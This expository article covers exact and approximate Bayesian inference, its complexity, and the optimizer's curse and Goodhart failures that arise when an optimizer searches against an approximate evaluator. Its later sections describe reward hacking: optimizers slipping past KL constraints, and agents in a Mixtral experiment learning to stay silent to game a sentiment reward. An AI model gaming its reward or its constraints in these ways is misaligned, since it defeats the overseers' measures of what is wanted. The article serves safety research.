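# Intractable Bayesian inference and the exploitation of approximate posteriors

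## What are a Bayesian evaluator, an approximate posterior and an optimizer?

Bayesian inference is a way of revising beliefs using evidence. It starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence is observed. A likelihood gives the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, which gives the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence is observed. A Bayesian evaluator is a system that uses these probabilities to score things. It may score a plan by its expected value or a claim by its posterior probability.

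Bayes' rule is one line of algebra, but the sums it requires can grow so quickly with the size of the model that practical evaluators often compute an approximate posterior instead. This is the distribution that a feasible algorithm returns in place of the exact one. The approximation may be close on some inputs and far off on others. These errors matter most when there is an optimizer, which is any process that searches for inputs the evaluator scores highly. The optimizer can be a person, a program or a training procedure. Its search can end at exactly the inputs where the approximation makes the score too high.

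### A belief network worked by hand

A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a variable, and arrows run into it from its parents, the variables on which it directly depends. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. *9.3 Belief Networks*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, uses the example of a building with a fire alarm. We need only four of the example's yes/no variables. Fire and Tampering have no parents, and Alarm depends on both of them. Smoke depends only on Fire, and it doesn't set off the alarm because the alarm reacts to heat.

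| Variable | Condition | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | none | 0.01 |
| Tampering | none | 0.02 |
| Alarm | fire and tampering | 0.5 |
| Alarm | fire, no tampering | 0.99 |
| Alarm | no fire, tampering | 0.85 |
| Alarm | no fire, no tampering | 0.0001 |
| Smoke | fire | 0.9 |
| Smoke | no fire | 0.01 |

The joint distribution assigns a probability to every complete description of the situation. Four yes/no variables have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such descriptions, and the eight numbers in the table fix all sixteen probabilities by multiplication:

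P(Fire, Tampering, Alarm, Smoke) = P(Fire) × P(Tampering) × P(Alarm | Fire, Tampering) × P(Smoke | Fire)

Now suppose the alarm sounds, and someone looks for smoke and sees none. These two observations are the evidence. They rule out twelve of the sixteen descriptions and leave four:

| Fire | Tampering | Product | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.000010 |
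| yes | no | 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.1 | 0.000970 |
| no | yes | 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.85 × 0.99 | 0.016662 |
| no | no | 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.0001 × 0.99 | 0.000096 |

The four numbers add up to 0.017738, which is the probability of the evidence. The two rows with a fire add up to 0.000980, so the posterior probability of fire is 0.000980 / 0.017738, or about 5.5%. The alarm alone would have raised the probability of fire from 1% to 37%, but the absence of smoke cancels most of that increase. Tampering, with a posterior probability of 94%, is the likely explanation.

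An evaluator can use a posterior to score plans. *12.3 Sequential Decisions*, from the same textbook, attaches costs to this network: calling the fire department costs 200 whether or not there is a fire, and failing to call during a fire costs 5,000. (Checking for smoke costs another 20, but once someone has checked, both plans include that cost, so it can be ignored.) A plan's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each weighted by its posterior probability. Calling scores −200. With a posterior probability of fire of 0.0553, not calling scores 0.0553 × −5,000, or about −276. The evaluator should recommend calling, even though a fire is unlikely, because calling scores higher whenever the probability of fire is above 4%.

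### Why the sum grows as 2^n

The calculation went through every combination of values of the two unobserved variables, which made four rows. Each further yes/no variable doubles the number of rows, so a network with n such variables has 2^n combinations. That is more than a billion for thirty variables and about 1.3 × 10^30 for a hundred. A machine that added a billion terms per second would need about forty trillion years to add up the terms for a hundred variables.

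Much of this work can often be avoided with variable elimination, the main method explained in *9.5 Exact Probabilistic Inference*. It uses the identity xy + xz = x(y + z). In the fire network, the smoke term does not depend on tampering, so we can move it outside the sum over tampering and multiply by it once. In a long chain, where each variable depends only on the one before it, the same method reduces the work from 2^n terms to a number of steps proportional to n. The order of elimination matters a lot, as the lecture notes *Exact Inference* also stress. But in a densely connected network, no order saves enough work, because summing out a variable creates a new table over all its neighbours, and these tables become exponentially large.

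Complexity theory addresses whether some cleverer method could always avoid this difficulty. It classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. We need a few of its terms, and the formula "(x or y) and not z" illustrates most of them. The formula has three yes/no variables and therefore eight possible assignments.

- **P** is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length. Checking whether one given assignment makes the formula true is such a problem.
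- **NP** is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is the standard example: does any assignment make the formula true? Here one does (x yes, y no, z no), and the assignment is the proof.
- A problem is **NP-hard** if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.
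- **#P** (read "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that go with NP. How many assignments make the formula true? Three of the eight.
- **PP** is the class of majority problems. Do more than half of the assignments make the formula true? Three of eight do not, so the answer is no.

Taking a vote among random assignments can't reliably determine whether a majority of all assignments satisfy a formula, because in PP the margin above one half may shrink exponentially with the size of the input, as Kwisthout explains in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*. If a formula with a hundred variables has a majority of a single assignment, no feasible number of random trials will reveal it. PP contains NP, and complexity theorists assume that it is strictly larger, as *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) notes.

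These classes are relevant to belief networks because a network can encode a formula. Let x, y and z be fair coins, and add a node that is true exactly when the formula is. The node is true with probability 3/8 because 3 of the 8 assignments satisfy the formula, so computing this probability amounts to counting the satisfying assignments. Exact inference is therefore NP-hard in general, and Huggins (2013) reports in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that approximation with a guaranteed error is NP-hard too.

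### Approximate posteriors and the distance from the exact one

In practice, all but the smallest evaluators use one of a few kinds of approximation. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the exact posterior by a stated measure. Sampling methods draw random cases and estimate probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs. The best known, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), takes its cases from a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Amortized inference trains a neural network once, on many examples, to map any observation straight to an approximate posterior.

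Approximate inference methods differ in their accuracy guarantees. *Belief network inference* (Poole, 2023) describes sampling as giving probabilistic bounds, such as an answer within 0.1 of the correct one 95% of the time, and variational methods as giving a best-effort answer that may be good enough.

The usual measure of closeness in variational inference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For an approximation q and an exact posterior p it is

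KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible values x. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, give a neat account of how it enters. The exact posterior is itself the answer to an optimization problem over all distributions: find the q that fits the data well while keeping a small KL divergence from the prior. Standard variational inference keeps that objective and only narrows the set of distributions allowed to compete.

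An approximation can have a small KL divergence and still change the recommended action. In the fire network, with the alarm sounding and no smoke, the exact probability of fire is 0.055. Suppose an algorithm returns 0.03. The KL divergence is only about 0.007 (in natural logarithms), but the score for not calling rises from −276 to −150. Calling scores −200, so the recommendation changes from calling to not calling. KL divergence is also asymmetric. If the approximation q gives fire a probability of zero, KL(q‖p) is still only 0.057, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because the exact posterior p gives some probability to an event that q rules out.

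### Three sources of error

An evaluator can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to approximation. Knoblauch and colleagues list three assumptions behind the standard posterior, each of which can fail separately: the prior correctly expresses what the modeller knows, some setting of the model matches the process that generated the data, and computing power is unlimited.

A wrong prior can produce a misleading posterior even when the arithmetic is correct. If the modeller had put the chance of fire at one in a thousand instead of the correct one in a hundred, the same alarm without smoke would have yielded a posterior of 0.6% and a recommendation not to call. More data usually correct this kind of error, provided that the prior did not rule out the truth and the rest of the model is sound. But Knoblauch and colleagues point out that, with a fixed amount of data, a bad enough prior can make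 the posterior arbitrarily inappropriate.

A model that omits the true explanation is worse, because the error can persist however many observations come in. The fire network, for example, has no variable for a fire drill. If a drill sets off the alarm, exact inference will still assign 99.6% of the probability to fire, tampering or both, since the network includes almost no other explanation. Poole and Mackworth's textbook suggests a partial remedy for a different network, which models household wiring. It adds a variable for whether the model is appropriate at all, so that very strange observations can lower confidence in the model.

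The remaining error, and the one at issue here, is the inference gap. The algorithm returns something other than what Bayes' rule implies for the stated prior, tables and evidence. Knoblauch and colleagues observe that most traditional sciences could ignore this gap because collecting data cost far more than even the slowest computation, but large-scale machine learning cannot. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise describes priors, likelihoods and "especially computational feasibility" as hard to ensure in practice.

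The inference gap measures how far an approximation is from the exact posterior, not from the truth. When the prior or the model is bad, the exact posterior is a poor target, and an approximation may be closer to the truth by luck. Knoblauch and colleagues propose replacing the exact posterior as the target. But it is the right reference for studying what approximation alone does to an evaluator, because comparing against it holds the other errors fixed.

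### What counts as exploitation

Let x be an input to the evaluator: a plan, together with whatever evidence the evaluator receives. Let S(x) be its exact score, the one that the exact posterior would give, and Ŝ(x) the approximate score that the evaluator actually reports. The input x is an exploit if

Ŝ(x) − S(x) ≥ m,

where m is a margin, fixed in advance, that is large for the decision at hand. An optimizer exploits the evaluator when its search returns such an input. A plan that scores well both exactly and approximately, and then turns out badly, is no exploit in this sense. It takes advantage of the prior or the model, or it was simply unlucky.

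A deliberately crude approximation illustrates the definition in the fire network. It takes the most probable complete description that fits the evidence and treats it as certain. The table applies this approximation to the plan "do not call" for every combination of what the evaluator might learn about the alarm and the smoke.

| Alarm | Smoke | Exact probability of fire | Exact score | Approximate score | Overstatement |
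|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | unknown | 0.010 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| yes | unknown | 0.367 | −1,834 | 0 | 1,834 |
| no | unknown | 0.0002 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| unknown | yes | 0.476 | −2,381 | 0 | 2,381 |
| unknown | no | 0.001 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| yes | yes | 0.981 | −4,906 | −5,000 | −94 |
| yes | no | 0.055 | −276 | 0 | 276 |
| no | yes | 0.018 | −90 | 0 | 90 |
| no | no | 0.00002 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

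If m is 200, the cost of a call, three inputs qualify as exploits: an alarm with the smoke unknown, smoke with the alarm unknown, and an alarm without smoke. These are the only inputs for which the evaluator recommends the wrong plan, although the approximation is off by up to 94 on the other six. A tester who tried only those six would have called the evaluator reliable.

The definition of an optimizer does not require intent, which varies greatly among optimizers. An arsonist who knows how the approximation works, for example, can deliberately target the gap between the approximate and exact scores. When both alarm and smoke are reported, the evaluator recommends a call, so the arsonist cuts the wire that reports the alarm. The evaluator now has only smoke as evidence, scores "do not call" at 0 and does not recommend a call. Exact inference on the same evidence would put the chance of fire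 at 48% and recommend the call. To find such a gap, an optimizer needs knowledge of the algorithm, many chances to query it, or an independent way to estimate the exact score.

A building-management program that just picks the higher-scoring plan does not represent the exact score or try to deceive anyone, but it still chooses "do not call" in all three bad cases. The mechanism is general because an approximate score is the exact score plus an error, so selecting for a high approximate score also selects for a high error. If a hundred plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, the top-scoring plan ranks first only because of its error. That error will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.9 with ten thousand plans.

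A training procedure that adjusts a program step by step towards higher scores is normally a selector of this kind, with no intent to exploit the evaluator. But it may try millions of candidates, and what it finds can be as odd as anything a deliberate attacker would have built.

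## Would an exact Bayesian evaluator be safe to optimize against?

An evaluator with unlimited computing power would have no inference gap, so an optimizer could not exploit it in the sense just defined. That alone doesn't make it safe to optimize against, because its scores might still mislead whoever relies on the winner. If the prior and the likelihood are right, however, a short proof shows that the scores do not mislead on average.

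### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied an analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. Their example (reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*) is a smaller version of the hundred equally good plans. It has three options, all worth exactly zero, and the highest estimate averages 0.85 standard deviations above that true value.

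To see why this happens in general, let μ_i be the true value of option i and V_i its estimate. An unbiased estimate is one that averages μ_i when the true values are held fixed. The highest estimate must average at least as much as the estimate of the truly best option, which gives

E[max V_i | μ] ≥ max μ_i ≥ E[μ_chosen | μ].

The left side is what the analyst expects, and the right side is what the analyst gets.

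Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values, treat the estimates as evidence about them, and rank the options by posterior mean. Write V for all the estimates together and m_i(V) = E[μ_i | V] for the posterior mean of option i. Let i* be the option with the highest posterior mean. Once V is fixed, i* is fixed too, so

E[μ_i* | V] = m_i*(V), and therefore E[μ_i* − m_i*(V)] = 0.

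On average, the chosen option is worth exactly what the evaluator predicted. The proof doesn't use the fact that i* has the highest posterior mean, so it holds for any rule that picks an option on the basis of V. The size of the search therefore makes no difference, and the average disappointment is zero whether the option is chosen from three or from a billion.

An unbiased estimate is right on average for given true values, which the analyst does not know, whereas a posterior mean is right on average for given estimates, which the analyst does know when making the choice.

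### Adding an inference error

Now write the approximate score as Ŝ(x) = S(x) + e(x), where e(x) is the inference error. Let x̂ be the plan with the highest reported score and x* the plan with the highest exact score. Since x̂ came out on top, S(x̂) + e(x̂) ≥ S(x*) + e(x*), which rearranges to

e(x̂) − e(x*) ≥ S(x*) − S(x̂) ≥ 0.

Suppose also that the errors average zero whatever the exact scores are. The exact scores alone determine which plan is x*, so e(x*) averages zero. On average, the chosen plan's error is therefore at least as large as the exact value lost by choosing it instead of x*, so the choice itself introduces bias.

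Suppose the exact scores and the errors are independent and standard normal. Reported scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 reported scores averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. The exact score and the error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that on average.

| Options searched | Highest reported score | Exact score of that option | Highest exact score available |
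|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The larger search increases the overstatement from 2.3 to 3.4. With an exploit margin of m = 3, the winner among a million options would usually count as an exploit, while the winner among a thousand usually would not. But the larger search also finds a better option. Each extra point of reported score brings half a point of exact score, because the exact scores contribute half of the variance. If the errors had a variance of 9, each extra point would bring only a tenth of a point, but the exact score would still rise.

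In this example the evaluator makes a bad forecast but a sensible choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, says that, in general, the curse makes estimates of value over-optimistic but doesn't make the decisions bad. That is right when all the errors have the same variance, because correcting for them shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. It fails when the variances differ. If plan A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, it is worth 1.5 on average. If plan B scores 4 with an error variance of 4, it is worth only 0.8 on average, yet it ranks first. Inference gaps are likely to be unequal in this way. In the fire network, the crude approximation was off by a tenth of a point on one input and by more than two thousand points on another.

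Given the distribution of its own errors, an evaluator could apply Smith and Winkler's remedy a second time, treating its reported score as a noisy measurement of the exact one. *AISC team report*, written in 2023 by participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp, considers this step. The second calculation must also have a prior and be feasible, so in practice it yields another approximate score, and maximizing that score selects for its errors. The team guesses, without claiming a proof, that further levels of correction don't help, because an agent that could improve its beliefs by adding a level must have computed the previous level badly.

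### When more search makes things worse

The exact score kept rising in the worked example because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. An option with a reported score of 10 could have an exact score of 5 and an error of 5, or an exact score of 0 and an error of 10. The first combination is about 70 billion times as likely, since a normal distribution makes one deviation of 10 far less probable than two of 5.

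Suppose instead that an error exceeds x with probability 1/(2x³), for every x above 1, and falls below −x equally often. The errors still average zero, but an error of 10 is no longer remarkable. If an option's reported score is 10, its exact score is now about 17,000 times as likely to be 0 as 5. Among 1,000 options, the one with the highest reported score typically has a reported score of about 9 and an exact score of about 0.5. Among a million options, the one with the highest reported score typically has a reported score of about 90 and an exact score below 0.05, so the larger search returns a worse option, hardly better than one drawn at random.

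Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy, regular tail, sufficiently heavier than the true value's. Then, as the threshold rises, the expected true value of options that score above it approaches the average over all options. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound.

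A common safeguard, limiting the KL divergence between the optimizer's behaviour and that of a trusted starting policy, also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. With the error distribution above, an optimizer can produce outputs that score above 1,000 one time in a thousand. This raises the average reported score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of about 0.014. Producing outputs that score above a million one time in a million raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.00003. The reported score can therefore rise under any positive limit on the divergence, and the true value need not rise with it.

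Whether real evaluators have such errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings of text. The rewards for text from a language model were roughly normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, the distribution was harder to classify in one of the two models. They also searched for high-scoring strings and found no extreme scores, but any search could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light-tailed rewards are evidence that the errors are also light-tailed, but they don't prove it.

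Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The evaluator is unbiased at every true value. Yet a report of 10 almost certainly comes from the middle band, because an error of 9 is far likelier than a true value of 10. However high the threshold, then, the expected true value of the selected options stays below about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, since options at the top of the band need the smallest error to qualify, but their point is unaffected.)

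Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from such results that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization turns harmful. They therefore want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. Their conclusion depends on the lack of a mathematical description of the errors. If the errors are independent and normal, further optimization never turns harmful, so a developer who could establish how the errors are distributed in the tails, and what they depend on, would know a good deal about how much search is safe. Both are difficult to establish because ordinary testing almost never reaches the inputs in the tail.

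### The kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. They call the effect of random error *regressional*, and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. An *extremal* failure occurs when the measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A *causal* failure occurs when acting on the measure changes its relation to the goal. For example, someone who uses a wind model to site a great many windmills may slow the wind that the model predicted. An *adversarial* failure requires another agent with different aims. Their example is the possibly apocryphal story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras.

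An inference gap can produce several of these failures. An approximation tuned on typical inputs may fail on extreme ones, and an adversary may exploit the gap, as the arsonist did by cutting the alarm wire. Exact inference would remove both failures. It would not fix the windmill error if the model left out the windmills' effect on the wind, because that error is in the model.

### Does properly represented uncertainty defeat Goodhart failures?

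AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that Bayesian uncertainty can solve the Goodhart problem. In his view, designers who don't know the right utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is) should give the system a probability distribution over many utility functions and have it maximize the expected utility. If they account for all their uncertainty well, he writes, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". Abram Demski quotes this in his reply, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), where he also withdraws his own earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats the regressional kind of Goodhart problem.

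Demski's intuition is that a weighted average of roughly correct utility functions is itself roughly correct, so if such functions are dangerous to optimize hard, it is unclear why the average should be safe. Smith and Winkler's theorem supports Armstrong's side, because it implies that the average is special if its weights are the right posterior probabilities. The dispute is therefore about what "right" requires and whether anyone can achieve it.

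Demski's first requirement is calibration, meaning that the evaluator's estimates can't be improved by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. Bayesian updating does not guarantee this. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example models the standard normal errors as measurement noise. The exact posterior mean is then half the measured value. If the evaluator wrongly believes that the true values have a variance of 4 instead of 1, it will multiply by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and predict 3.7 for the best of 1,000 options when that option is worth 2.3. Someone comparing its predictions with outcomes would soon notice the error, but no amount of evidence will reveal it to the evaluator if every hypothesis in its prior has a variance of 4.

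Calibration also has limits, as Demski acknowledges, because a system can learn to correct only errors it has encountered often enough. Suppose an evaluator is exact on 999 out of 1,000 inputs and overstates the remaining one by 10 points. A test on 100 random inputs has a 90% chance of finding no errors. A search over 10,000 inputs will almost certainly find an overstated input and rank it first. This is an extremal failure, which is hard to predict from the evaluator's record on ordinary inputs.

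The prior with the wrong variance fails because it violates realizability, the assumption that at least one hypothesis in the prior is true. Demski thinks realizability cannot hold for an explicit model of the outside world, because the world is far more complicated than anything a system inside it could represent. Armstrong replied that he defines the desired utility as the output of a specified process for constructing it from human preferences, so the correct answer is in the hypothesis space by definition. He added that designers don't have to foresee every future problem, but they do need preferences under which each one will count as a problem when it arises.

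Armstrong's definition avoids the objection, but he says the set of possible utilities must be massive enough for designers to be confident that nothing is missing. A hypothesis space that large spreads the prior thinly and makes exact inference harder. The definition also leaves open whether people have a utility function for the process to find, which Demski doubts.

Even if the true utility function is in the prior, an exact Bayesian evaluator can choose a plan that scores 0 on it. Suppose all utilities run from 0 to 1 and the true function has a weight of 0.4. Plan A yields 0.5 under every hypothesis. Plan B yields 0 under the true one and 1 under all the others, so its expected utility is 0.6 and the evaluator chooses it. Demski's first estimate is that the true function is guaranteed to influence the choice only if its weight is above one half. With such a weight, a plan that scores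 0 on the true function has an expected utility of less than one half, while a plan that scores 1 on it has more than one half.

Armstrong answered that this analysis assumes a utility function that is roughly linear in resources. Human values may be fragile, meaning that losing one key ingredient destroys most of the value. He compares such a function to a smoothed minimum, in which the lowest-scoring feature dominates the total. Suppose that plan B destroys a key ingredient and yields −100 under the true function. With a weight of 0.4 on that function, the plan's expected utility is 0.4 × −100 + 0.6, or −39.4, and the evaluator rejects it. The evaluator would reject plan B at any weight above about 0.5%, because the loss is large enough to outweigh the plan's advantage under the other hypothesis.

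Armstrong's reply is strong for an exact evaluator but much weaker for an approximate one, because the veto depends on good inference. Suppose plan B has a 5% chance of destroying the ingredient and otherwise yields 0 under the true function. Its exact expected utility is −1.4, well below plan A's. An approximate evaluator that puts the chance at 0.1% will score plan B at 0.56 and choose it. A small error in a small probability matters more when the loss is larger, and an optimizer that searches many plans will tend to find the ones whose risks the evaluator underestimates.

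Demski's remaining point is that an evaluator may need to choose at random against an adversary, which simply maximizing expected utility never requires. In a guessing game where the opponent can predict the evaluator's choice, any fixed rule loses every time, while a coin toss loses only half the time. Demski sees promise in quantilization, which picks at random among the better options instead of taking the best. He grants that a Bayesian can reason about opponents too, so this is an objection to the simple version of Armstrong's claim, not to Bayesian reasoning in general.

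By the end of the exchange, they agreed that extra information about the uncertainty reduces Goodhart failures, but were unsure whether it can eliminate those failures. Demski hoped it would help that plausible hypotheses all generalize from the same data, which should make it hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing one, but he did not think this was quite enough.

### An exact imitator that gives little protection

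In Smith and Winkler's theorem, the evaluator maximizes a posterior mean that estimates what its user wants. Designers often instead have an optimizer pursue some other, imperfect reward and use a Bayesian model of trusted behaviour to constrain it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this arrangement can fail even when inference is exact.

The arrangement has three policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The trusted policy τ is the one human demonstrators follow. The base policy β is a Bayesian prediction of what those humans would do, learned from a record of their actions. The optimizer's proposed policy π may collect as much reward as it can while KL(π‖β) stays within a set limit. Developers of language models use a KL penalty of the same kind in reinforcement learning, which trains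 a model by rewarding its outputs.

Good imitation makes KL(τ‖β) small, but not KL(π‖τ). Suppose the imitator has too little evidence to rule out an action that the humans never take, so it gives that action some probability. An optimizer that copies the imitator exactly then has KL(π‖β) = 0 but KL(π‖τ) = ∞.

The main theorem shows that this problem is worse in situations without precedent. Cohen and colleagues take the imitator to be Solomonoff induction, an idealized, uncomputable form of Bayesian prediction. Its hypotheses are all the computable models, and each gets a prior weight of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of its shortest program. The proof has four steps.

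1. Choose a simple event E that has never yet happened. For every model of the humans, construct a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens and afterwards predicts near-optimal pursuit of the reward.
2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. This covers the description of the reward function, the description of E, one further number that the search for a good policy needs, and a small constant. The twin's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
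3. Since E has never happened, the two have made the same predictions about all the data so far. No evidence has favoured either, and the ratio of their posterior weights is still at least 2^−Δ.
4. When E happens, the imitator must therefore give the twins' behaviour at least that share of its probability. An optimizer can adopt this behaviour for the rest of its life at a total KL cost of at most about Δ bits.

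If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million, so anyone sampling from it would rarely see the switch. But an optimizer limited to 20 bits could make the switch with certainty, and it would need to use those bits only once.

The bound does not depend on how much the imitator has learned. Simple unprecedented events become scarcer with more data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The imitator also makes no error of inference, because it should be unsure what people would do in a situation nobody has seen. The optimizer exploits that uncertainty by choosing actions the imitator cannot rule out. This matters only when near-maximal reward is bad, which they assume because real reward functions are imperfect.

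Their experiment tests part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward for more positive ones. Mixtral also served as the base policy, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, the agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agents did this less consistently.

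A policy that always does what a model does in one of 22,000 conversations has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the agents had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and rated the unoptimized teacher above the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

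Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian, and the experiment does not test the theorem's premise that reward-maximizing behaviour has a short description *because* it maximizes a simple reward. The behaviour in the experiment was silence, which is simple whatever the reward. The experiment does support the claim that an optimizer can steer a good imitator, at only a small penalty, into simple behaviour that the people it imitates would not show.

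Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the posterior average with a pessimistic imitator. It considers every model with enough posterior weight and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. If the true model is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans it imitates would, so a KL budget measured against it is at least as strict as one measured against the humans. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. The proposal is as intractable as exact Bayesian imitation, and nobody yet knows how to approximate it without losing the guarantee.

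## How hard is inference in a belief network, exactly and approximately?

Smith and Winkler's guarantee requires exact posterior means, which an evaluator can compute only if exact inference is feasible for its model. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in general, and the earlier example with three fair coins indicated why. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference remains NP-hard even when the permitted error is almost as large as that of a blind guess. Both proofs encode a formula as a network, as in the coin example.

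### Exact inference counts satisfying assignments

Take the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3).

Each bracket is a clause, and an assignment satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. The corresponding network has seven true/false nodes:

- X1, X2 and X3 are fair coins without parents, one for each variable.
- C1, C2 and C3 stand for the clauses. The parents of a clause node are the variables in that clause. Its table gives "true" a probability of 1 if their values satisfy the clause and 0 if they do not.
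- Y has the three clause nodes as parents and is true exactly when all of them are.

The coin flips determine the values of the other four nodes, so the network has only eight possible cases, each with probability 1/8.

| X1 | X2 | X3 | C1 | C2 | C3 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| true | true | false | true | false | true | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | true | **true** |
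| true | false | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| false | true | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| false | false | true | false | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | true | true | false |

Two of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so Pr(Y = true) = 1/4. For a formula with n variables, Pr(Y = true) is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. This probability is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so Cooper showed that exact inference is at least as hard as satisfiability. Multiplying the probability by 2^n gives the number of satisfying assignments, so exact inference is also #P-hard.

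The argument works only if the network is about as small as the formula. With 400 clauses, a single "and" node Y would have 400 parents and a table with 2^400 rows. Kwisthout and de Campos avoid this in *Lecture notes* by giving each logical operator its own node, so a chain of two-parent "and" nodes replaces the single large one. A formula with 100 variables and 400 three-variable clauses then needs only 4,896 table entries: 100 for the coins, 3,200 for the clauses and 1,596 for the chain.

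They also prove an upper limit on the difficulty by showing that deciding whether an event h has probability above a threshold q is in PP, the class of majority problems. The proof uses a machine that draws one random case from the network. For some small constant c, the machine accepts with probability 1/2 + (1 − q)c if h occurred and 1/2 − qc if it did not. Its overall probability of accepting is 1/2 + (Pr(h) − q)c, which is above one half exactly when Pr(h) is above q.

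Counting satisfying assignments can be hard even when deciding satisfiability is easy. Every clause in the example has two variables, and the satisfiability of such formulas can be decided in linear time. Monotone formulas, which contain no negations, are even easier, because setting every variable to true satisfies them. Yet Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting satisfying assignments is intractable even for monotone formulas and for Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one unnegated variable. For most of these restricted classes, even approximating the count is intractable. An evaluator may therefore be able to determine quickly that an event is possible but have no feasible way to compute its probability.

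### Why an error just below one half is still NP-hard

An absolute approximation is an estimate within a fixed distance ε of the true probability. Always answering 0.5 achieves ε = 0.5 without any inference. Kwisthout reports Dagum and Luby's theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller ε for conditional probabilities unless P = NP.

To see why, suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm could estimate every conditional probability with an error below one half. It could then find a satisfying assignment for any satisfiable formula:

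1. Build the network for the formula and estimate Pr(X1 = true | Y = true). Conditioning on Y = true leaves only the satisfying assignments, all equally probable, so the exact value is the share of them in which x1 is true.
2. If the estimate is one half or more, the exact value cannot be 0. Some satisfying assignment therefore has x1 true, so fix x1 as true. If the estimate is below one half, the exact value cannot be 1, so fix x1 as false.
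3. Write the chosen value into the formula, build the network for the shorter formula, and repeat the step for x2 and every later variable.
4. Check whether the resulting assignment satisfies the original formula.

If the formula is satisfiable, each step preserves at least one satisfying assignment, so the final check succeeds. If it is unsatisfiable, the evidence Y = true has probability zero and the estimates are meaningless, but no assignment can pass the check. The procedure thus decides satisfiability with one estimate per variable.

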